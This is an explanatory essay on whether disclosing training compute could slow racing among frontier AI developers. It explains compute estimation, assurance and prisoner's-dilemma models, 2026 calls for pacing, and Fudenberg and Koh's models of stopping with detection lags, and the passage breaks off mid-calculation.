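# Can transparency about training compute slow the race between AI developers?

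## What training compute is and what it means to race

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. In 2026, several of their leaders said that they would prefer slower progress so that safety work could keep up, but that no company could achieve this alone. This is difficult partly because developers know little for certain about one another, and rarely know how much computation a rival uses to make a new model. Whether knowing this would lead them to race less or harder is an open question in economics and AI policy.

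### Counting the arithmetic

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output fits a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Frontier training runs take 10^25 FLOP or more, a one followed by 25 zeros.

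Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so compute is a rough proxy for capability. Lawmakers also use it this way. The European Union's AI Act sets 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for models that may pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models.

Some developers publish their training compute. For those that don't, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two main ways outsiders can estimate it. One is to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of data. The other is to count the chips and the time they ran.

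Counting from the design needs only a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. When the model processes a token (a word or a piece of a word), each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four per parameter, which brings the total to six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count in the calculation.

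Counting from the hardware multiplies four things:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical top speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of a run waiting for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large runs. If a developer runs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips for 100 days, each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second for 8.64 million seconds. At 35 per cent utilisation, the total is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly eight times the figure for Llama. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days, but not the utilisation, could still make a reasonable estimate without seeing the code, because Epoch AI's typical range gives a total between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

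Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from a brief disclosure. A blog post gave the compute used to train ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, as "roughly 2500 V100-days" (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). From that phrase, Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming a number format and 30 per cent utilisation.

But developers often publish neither the data nor the chip-time. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as of April 2024, and another 86 that might have qualified but whose developers had not confirmed the details. Epoch AI grades its estimates by precision. The best are accurate to within a factor of three either way, the middle grade to within a factor of ten, and the speculative ones to within a factor of about thirty. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reporting,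 is speculative. Rahman and colleagues used a growth rate for frontier training compute of fourfold per year. At that rate, a tenfold error equals more than a year and a half of growth, and a rival with no better information could not tell which of two developers was ahead.

When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, Epoch AI can fall back on estimating it from test scores. It fits a curve of test scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads the unknown figure off the curve. This is reasonable for a database but of little use to a rival, because the estimate is derived from test scores the rival already had.

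Epoch AI's training compute figure for a model includes pretraining, the long first phase on general data, but not later fine-tuning, which Epoch lists in a separate column. The figure covers only the final version of the system, so it leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and the computing that serves customers. A developer could therefore truthfully report a modest training run while using far more compute on research towards the next one.

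### Two harms that go by one name

A developer races when it goes faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if it had no rivals. A company with no competitors might still develop AI quickly because the product is worth a lot of money, so developing AI quickly is not necessarily racing.

A developer can race by speeding up its work or by reducing safety. Suppose a developer plans to finish a model in June and then test it for eight weeks, but learns that a rival has made progress. If it starts the work three months earlier and keeps the eight weeks of testing, it has changed only its pace. If it keeps the June date and cuts the testing to two weeks, it has reduced safety without changing its pace. Both responses are racing, and a policy that prevents one may not prevent the other. For instance, a developer that learned it was comfortably ahead might go back to eight weeks of testing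 but continue at full speed.

Economists have mostly modelled how far developers push a technology separately from how much safety they give up for speed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far two firms push a technology before they stop. Each advance of the frontier may raise the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. A disaster ends all profits for both firms. A firm can stop advancing, but it cannot invest in safety and continue. Fudenberg and Koh contrast their approach with a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

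In practice each harm makes the other worse, and the proposals of 2026 aim to reduce both. They call for pacing, which means advancing capability more slowly than one could so that safety work keeps up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now. His reason for slowing down differs from the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the risk ends when development ends. If Amodei is right, a developer that slows down gains little unless it uses the time for safety work.

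### What a developer could disclose, when and to whom

Disclosure here means that a developer makes a fact about its training known to someone outside the company. People who favour "transparency" can have quite different facts in mind.

| Fact | What it might look like | What rivals would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | The latest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP | How good the model is, and how much went into experiments |
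| Total compute | All the computing a developer did in a year | How much of it went into any one model |
| Capability | Test results for an unreleased model | What the model cost, and how soon a better one will follow |
| Decision to stop | The developer has halted its run until March | Whether this is true, and how far the run had got |

Compute, capability and a decision to stop are easy to confuse, which makes it easy to misapply the theory. Most of the formal models concern what developers know about rivals' capability or their decision to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, for example, firms watch for the moment when the other firm stops, and neither reports a number of operations. Drawing a conclusion about training compute from these models requires a further argument, such as that a rival's compute figures would reveal a stop, and that argument may fail.

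The usefulness of disclosing training compute depends on when the developer does it. A figure declared before a run describes a plan. Rivals have time to respond to it, but the developer can also change its mind or announce a plan it doesn't have. A figure disclosed during a run shows what the developer is doing now, which rivals need to know to notice a slowdown soon after it begins. The time between a change of course and the moment others learn of it is the detection lag. A figure disclosed after a run describes only what the developer has already done, and by then the model may be on sale, so rivals can test it for themselves.

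Forms of transparency also differ in who receives the information. A developer might publish its compute figures, report them in confidence to a regulator, open its records to an auditor, or tell its rivals directly. A confidential report may help a regulator a great deal but give rivals no new information. An auditor can confirm to outsiders that a developer is keeping a promise without disclosing the figures behind it.

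Publication also creates common knowledge, which private channels may not. If two developers each receive an accurate, confidential briefing on the other, they have mutual knowledge, meaning that each knows the relevant fact about its rival. But neither may know that the other has been briefed, so a developer that slows down cannot count on its rival having seen it. If both figures appear on a public website, they become common knowledge, meaning that each developer knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. The difference is slight if the aim is to correct a mistaken belief, but large if each developer will slow down only when it expects the other to notice and follow.

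### The calls for pacing in 2026

Before 2026, the public case for disclosing training compute had little to do with racing. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to report their compute so that others could distinguish gains due to scale from those due to better methods, forecast new capabilities, and have something definite to regulate. The link with racing became pressing once the heads of competing developers began saying they would slow down if the others did.

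In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not go that far. On a panel with Hassabis, he said he preferred Hassabis's longer forecast for the arrival of human-level AI to his own and wished the field could slow down to match it. Later accounts have mixed up the two statements. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes to Amodei the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," and Fudenberg and Koh, citing the same newsletter, set them beside Hassabis's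 answer about a pause. The World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript attributes the words to Hassabis, and in it they refer to a slower arrival of human-level AI.

Amodei also made a more important remark, that it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh quote it to introduce a model of two rival firms, but on the panel Amodei was explaining why "geopolitical adversaries" stood in the way. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. So in January, at least one AI company leader did not think the companies were the main obstacle to an agreement.

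The employees were more pessimistic about the companies, arguing that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 people at the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. The count soon passed 1,200. The signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, did not ask for a pause. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also collected their disagreements. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the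 start-up Thinking Machines, thought the statement's main value was in building shared awareness that coordination was necessary, which is close to saying that he signed to create common knowledge.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei included the amount of training compute among the things developers might agree to limit. The firm warned that competitors who agree to slow their products down may break US antitrust law. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models,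 backed the call the same day.

By the end of November, Amodei had come to prefer blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety over capping compute, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported, though he gave no values for the thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a position well apart from Hassabis's answer at Davos. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and delayed the start of its next big training run. Some critics thought these measures were too weak. Congressman Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*,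 wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei's three steps and five principles don't include publishing compute figures. But a developer that agrees to slow down will want to see whether its rivals have done the same, and compute is one of the few things about a training run that can be counted. There are four positions on whether disclosing it would help. The first is that disclosure calms a race, either because developers who see the facts drop exaggerated fears of one another or because each will slow down once it can see the others doing so. The second is that knowing where rivals stand makes a race more dangerous, since a developer that finds a rival close by has more reason to cut corners. The third is that the effect may depend on how far apart the developers are, so the same figures would calm one race and intensify another. The fourth is that disclosure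 changes little by itself, because developers who know everything about one another will still race until a binding limit applies to them all.

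## The view that disclosure calms a race by correcting exaggerated fears

A developer that can't see its rivals' progress has to guess how fast they are moving. If it guesses too high, it may cut its own testing to keep up with a training run that no rival has started. Its rivals see that it has hurried but not why, and they hurry too. On this view, much of the AI race comes from such mistakes, and developers would calm down if they knew the facts about one another.

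### The security dilemma

The idea comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why states that are content with what they have still arm against each other. He answered that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. For example, a country that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid its neighbours' coasts, and the neighbours can't be sure that it won't.

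Jervis illustrated the role of suspicion with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each of them prefers stag to rabbit. But a hunter who leaves his post can catch a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. So even a hunter who wants the stag will desert if he thinks somebody else is about to. Voicing that suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to suspect him.

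Planners can also overlook the peaceful outcome. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

Another mistake is assuming that one's own good intentions are obvious. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. A developer that sees itself as the careful one could likewise mistake a rival's reaction to it for recklessness.

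Jervis thought that inspection could help when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to do so. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives some warning of trouble, but neither inspection nor a compute figure can show what the other side will want next year.

### Talk of a race

Writers on AI have added that talk of a race can help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including that developers would cut corners on safety. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly called the "AI arms race" story mistaken and a source of new risks.

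In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and its government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which the article treats as necessary for any serious state-led attempt to build AGI. However, the heads of several Chinese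 AI companies do say they are pursuing it.

The point about computing depends on compute being evidence of a rival's intentions. If that is right, knowing where China's chips are and how they are used should correct American fears. But those fears persisted after the Chinese plan was published, and some of the people who spread them were also raising money or fighting regulation. Better information can correct honest mistakes, but it will do less to reduce fears that some people find useful.

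Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, applied the argument to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Citing the political scientist Andrew Kydd, they take trust to mean confidence that others will cooperate in return, and they think it moves in spirals: a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and distrust spreads the same way. Their remedies include correcting the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do, and avoiding adversarial rhetoric that could become self-fulfilling. They also want more openness, but their examples are explaining release decisions and letting outsiders visit the lab, not disclosing training compute. They want companies to learn whether their rivals are behaving responsibly, and a compute figure is only indirect evidence of that.

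### The assurance game

Game theorists call the stag hunt an assurance game because the players lack only assurance about one another. Suppose two developers each choose between pacing and racing without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the same table applies to the other.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

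Both do best when both pace. But a developer that paces while its rival races gets nothing, so its choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to the rival pacing:

value of pacing = 4*p*

value of racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If its rival reasons the same way, both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to pace and get 4 each.

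Now suppose that developers must declare the size of their training runs. A developer that is pacing declares a small run 90 per cent of the time, and one that is racing does so 10 per cent of the time. The first developer starts from even odds and sees its rival declare a small run. By Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, its new belief is:

*p* = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

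Pacing is now worth 3.6 to the developer and racing 2.9, so it paces. Learning one fact was enough to change what it wanted to do, without a fine or a forced promise.

The result depends on how well the figure separates the two kinds of rival. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as a factor in whether states cooperate. If pacing developers declared small runs 60 per cent of the time and racing ones 40 per cent, a small declared run would raise a developer's belief that its rival is pacing only to 0.6, and the developer would go on racing. In practice the figure may not separate the two clearly, because it leaves out experiments. Even in an assurance game, a developer that has decided to race may also lie to appear to be pacing, since it gets 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival races.

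Developers with the most exaggerated fears also need the most evidence to be reassured. If a developer starts by giving its rival a 0.1 chance of pacing, the same 90-to-10 signal raises that belief only to 0.5, which is still too low. It would need a second, independent signal of the same strength to reach 0.9.

Making misplaced trust less harmful can also calm the race. Jervis observed that a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Similarly, if falling behind would ruin a cash-strapped developer, so that its payoff for pacing alone is −4 instead of 0, it needs to be at least 86 per cent sure that its rival will pace too. Some critics of the race with China think this fear is exaggerated. They argue in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly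 between competitors. On that account, a developer that falls behind can catch up. If the payoff for pacing alone is 1, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. Disclosing compute wouldn't by itself change these payoffs, but figures showing that laggards regularly catch up might change what developers believe the payoffs are.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The calming effect disappears if one number changes. Let the payoff for racing against a pacing rival rise from 3 to 5, because the prize for getting there first is larger. The value of racing becomes:

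5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2

This is greater than 4*p*, the expected payoff from pacing, for every possible *p*. The developer that learned of its rival's small run and now puts *p* at 0.9 expects 4.7 from racing and 3.6 from pacing, so it races, as it would have done without the news. Both developers would still prefer that both paced, since each gets 4 if both pace and 2 if both race, but neither will pace alone, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, a developer races because it fears its rival will race, but here it would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

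Jervis noted that the difference shrinks if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, because each can then punish the other for racing. Disclosure then serves a different purpose, which is to let a developer see a rival's change of course in time to respond.

### Which game the developers are in

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out that position before arguing against it, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. These are the payoffs of the assurance game with the top two exchanged, so the dispute is only over whether a player would rather win alone or have everyone hold back.

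Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and one can influence the opponent's choice. They also think winning is worth less than racers suppose, because the winner may be unable to dominate the losers and the race could end in catastrophe. They write mostly about states, as do Katzke and Futerman, who call the AI race a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

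*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), presents a model that can produce two different games. Two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for everyone. In the "Trust" world, both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will exploit it. In the "Preemption" world, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level. The Trust world appears when the states think losing control of the technology would be bad enough.

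A much simpler calculation, using the same 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, shows roughly how bad a catastrophe must be for a state to prefer a mutual pause. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, and two equal states each have an even chance of winning if both pause. Each then expects 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, so it expects 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe. It prefers the mutual pause only if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. Someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility will readily accept that it is, but someone who expects a costly accident may not.

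The assurance game is harder to reach in a model of development teams. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models careless teams that work faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is near and carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the teams are collectively better off being careful once the risk passes 33 per cent. But teams that copy whatever succeeds stay careless until the risk reaches 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds the dilemma zone.

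Their payoffs imply a further dividing line inside that zone, at a setback risk of about 67 per cent. Two careful teams share the prize, while a careless team facing a careful one takes all of it, 1.5 times as fast, but only if it avoids the setback. At the dividing line, a team with a careful rival does equally well by being careful or careless. Below that line the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, where news about rivals changes nothing, and above it they are in an assurance game. The line is so high because a careless team in this model can lose only its winnings, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow for outcomes far worse than losing.

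Company leaders' statements don't settle whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis said at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company joined. That fits both games equally well, because in both everyone prefers a general pause to a general race. The games differ in whether he would still race if he knew that everyone else had stopped. Amodei came closer to addressing this when he said that he and Hassabis could work things out if China were out of the picture. His statement suggests that he thinks the companies need assurance and the states are the harder problem, though a leader who meant to race would also have a motive to say this.

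Whether disclosure slows the race depends mostly on how dangerous each developer thinks its own technology is, and rivals' compute figures have little bearing on that. A developer could know the size of every training run and still not know whether its rivals fear their own technology enough to stop.

### When the truth is worse than the fear

Fears can also be too small. Jervis gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. Partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War, the British were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and they tried to satisfy him. That policy would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure. An accurate picture of Hitler's aims would have rightly alarmed the British.

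Disclosure can also increase racing in the assurance game. Suppose a developer believes with probability 0.8 that its rival is pacing, and so paces too. The rival then declares a large run, which pacing developers do 10 per cent of the time and racing ones 90 per cent. The developer would have put the chance of such a declaration at 26 per cent. Its belief that the rival is pacing drops to about 0.31, and it starts to race. If the rival really was racing, the developer has avoided being exploited, but there is now more racing than before the disclosure.

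The effect of disclosure therefore depends on whether developers are already racing. A developer that is racing because it suspects its rivals may slow down on good news about them, and on bad news it carries on as before. If it is instead holding back because it trusts its rivals, disclosure can only push it towards racing. Leaders who say they would slow down if others did are describing the first situation, which favours disclosure. However, the game allows only two choices, and a real developer that is already racing could respond to bad news by racing harder.

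Something like this happened after the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a unilateral halt by citing the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The think tank used a rival's openly declared spending as a reason to keep going.

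Accurate news can't be expected to reassure someone whose beliefs were already sound. The developer that started from even odds would have moved to 0.9 after learning of a small run and to 0.1 after learning of a large one, and it had no reason to expect one more than the other. Disclosure can calm developers on the whole only if they overestimate their rivals beforehand, as Americans did during the missile-gap scare of the Cold War. The evidence that people overestimate their rivals in AI is mostly about how Washington sees Beijing. There is much less evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overestimate one another. They hire from the same pool of researchers and can test one another's released models, so they may already have a fair idea of where the others stand.

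## The view that developers will slow down only if rivals can see it

On this view, a developer that slows down loses little if its rivals notice at once and slow down too, but it loses a year's ground if they take a year to notice. Disclosure can therefore slow a race by letting developers respond to one another in time. This applies even to developers who never overestimated one another, because a developer can know where its rivals stand without knowing what they would do if it slowed down.

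Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, worked out the theory in two 2026 papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, from July, a developer that stops can never restart. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from September, developers can slow down and speed up as they like. Both papers assume two developers that care only about profit, and a disaster would end those profits for good.

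### Why a visible stop can end a race

In *Racing to Ruin*, the two developers advance at the same speed until they stop. Each developer's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

Suppose a developer's rival has already stopped. If the developer continues, its profits grow, but it risks losing them all at the hazard rate. It gains by continuing only while the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh write τ^R (tau-R) for the first moment when a developer level with its rival would rather stop, provided the rival stops too.

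For example, suppose that advancing raises a developer's own profits at a rate of 50 per cent per unit of time and lowers its rival's at 25 per cent. The hazard rate starts at 10 per cent and itself grows at 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent at:

τ^R = ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 4.0 units of time

If each developer sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium carries the technology past τ^R. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh prove the result by backward induction, reasoning from the end of the game to the beginning. If only one developer is still going at τ^R, it stops, because the hazard rate now outweighs the growth in its profits. When both are still going, each knows that the other will see it stop and then stop too, so stopping gives it a safe future with the two of them level. The best it could hope for by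 going on is to pull ahead while its rival stands still, and past τ^R even that is worth less than stopping, so it stops. The same reasoning works for any number of developers, since each stop leaves one fewer, until the last one stops too.

But τ^R may be far from safe. When both developers in the example advance together, each gains 50 per cent from its own progress and loses 25 per cent to its rival's, so their profits grow at only 25 per cent. They would do best to stop together when the hazard rate reaches 25 per cent, after 2.3 units of time, when the chance that disaster has already happened is 31 per cent. However, if either stopped then, the other would carry on alone to 4.0, so both continue to 4.0 even though each can see everything the other does. By that time the chance of disaster is 63 per cent.

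The result also holds only if stopping ends the danger. If a dangerous model stays dangerous after its developer stops work, the developer gives up further profits but still faces the risk it has already created. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case only growth in the hazard rate, not its level, can restrain a race. Under their stopping rule for this case, neither developer in the example would ever stop, however well it could see the other.

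### When news of a stop is slow

Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, at a rate ω (omega), so the average detection lag is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a developer that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still going or has already stopped.

A developer that stops first now loses customers to its rival during the lag because its own technology stands still, and it still faces the risk of disaster because the rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news arrives below a certain rate, nobody ever gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which both stop, so slow news makes this outcome possible but not certain.

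In their illustration, the hazard rate is a constant 100 per cent per unit of time, so a race lasts one unit on average before disaster. A developer's own progress raises its profits at 50 per cent, its rival's lowers them at 25 per cent, and it discounts future profits at 10 per cent. As a multiple of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 and stopping together is worth 10. The cutoff is:

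ω = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15

This is an average lag of 15 units of time, which is a surprisingly lenient requirement. When news is that slow, the rival of a developer that stops first has only a one in sixteen chance of hearing about it before a disaster. Stopping is still about as good as racing, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as the race. News has to be faster if developers are more impatient or gain more by advancing, and can be slower if the technology is more dangerous.

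When news is faster than the cutoff, both developers in this illustration eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, with the better technology, so the race past τ^R becomes a war of attrition in which both lose by holding out.

Fast news keeps this war short. A developer that holds out gains only the ground it makes before it hears that its rival has stopped, and that gain shrinks in proportion to the lag, while each unit of delay harms both developers as much as before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology overshoots τ^R by an amount of order 1/ω on average, so once the news is fast, halving the lag roughly halves the limit on the overshoot. Their general proof covers only very fast news, which means an average lag of less than about 0.055 units with the numbers above.

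### Trust and the temptation to wait

So far, each developer has been certain that its rival will stop when stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type, which never stops. In practice, this might be a company whose leaders don't believe in the danger. They use "trust" to mean the probability that the rival is willing to stop.

Two developers that are willing to stop can stop together on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears. Faster news helps a developer that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it undermines stopping together, because a developer then loses less by racing past the date until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both wait for confirmation, neither stops.

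The table uses the formulas and numbers in the illustration to show how this works for a developer that gives its rival about an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop (odds of 0.09). The columns for stopping together and for waiting assume that a willing rival stops on the expected date, while the column for stopping first assumes that it continues until it hears that the developer has stopped.

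| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for news, then stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 3.3, stopping together is better than waiting, so developers who expect each other to stop will do so. With a lag of 1, waiting is better than stopping together, and stopping first is worse than racing, so nobody stops and disaster is certain. With a lag of 0.5, stopping first is better than racing. Shortening the lag therefore makes the outlook worse before it makes it better. At this level of trust, stopping together is no longer better than waiting once the average lag falls below 2.3, and stopping first becomes better than racing only when it falls below 0.56.

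The exact conditions compare the odds that the rival is willing with two thresholds:

stopping together survives if odds ≥ (R − S) ÷ (J − W)

stopping first pays if odds > (R − S) ÷ (F − R)

Here R is the value of racing forever (1.18), S is the value of having stopped when the rival never will (0.74), and J is the value when both have stopped (10). W is the value of waiting for news when a willing rival has already stopped, and F is the value of stopping first when the rival is willing to follow. Faster news increases both W and F, which raises the threshold for stopping together and lowers the threshold for stopping first.

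When the odds are below both thresholds, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When they meet the threshold for stopping together but not the one for stopping first, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. When they also meet the threshold for stopping first, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but two willing developers may still fail to stop because each waits for the other to stop. The chance of this is at most the square of the ratio of that threshold to the odds, so it is no more than 25 per cent when the odds are twice the threshold.

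In the illustration, faster news can make disaster certain in this way only if a developer puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, faster news may still prevent a joint stop, but stopping first is already worthwhile without it. Below about 5 per cent, no speed of news is enough to make stopping first worthwhile. The range depends on the numbers chosen. The illustration uses a discount rate of 10 per cent, although the model's stated condition requires more than 25 per cent here. The formulas still give finite values at 10 per cent, but at 30 per cent the harmful range rises to about 16 to 27 per cent.

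Even for companies whose leaders say they want to slow down, 27 per cent may be realistic, because a developer with several rivals has to trust all of them. The danger remains if even one keeps going. If the developer thinks each of four rivals is 55 per cent likely to stop, and that their decisions are independent, the chance that all four will stop is only 9 per cent. The comparison is rough because the formulas are for two developers, but it suggests that moderate doubts about each rival could add up to serious distrust.

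A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore backfire where trust is low, while a large one would help. Developers could also build trust. Hassabis's answer at Davos gave his rivals some reason to think that Google DeepMind would stop if they did, though it included no information about the company's training. A binding promise would give them a stronger reason. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a separate model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously causes its competitors to slow down too.

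### Slowing down without stopping for good

The developers who propose pacing intend their stops to be temporary, like Anthropic's 14-day wait. The argument for τ^R assumes that a stop is permanent, so it fails when a developer can resume. A developer that sees its rival halt can't assume that the rival will stay where it is.

In the September model, each developer chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research moves a threshold forward at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is risk only while the leading developer's capability is above the threshold, and a pause doesn't remove that risk until safety research has caught up. Pacing means keeping capability equal to the threshold.

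In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh let the threshold move at half the maximum speed. A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the discount rate is 3. Suppose in addition that the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold. For two developers who start level with each other and with the threshold:

value of pacing forever = 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5 × (2 − 1)) = 0.4

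value of racing forever = 1 ÷ (3 − 2 + 1 + hazard rate) = 1 ÷ (2 + hazard rate)

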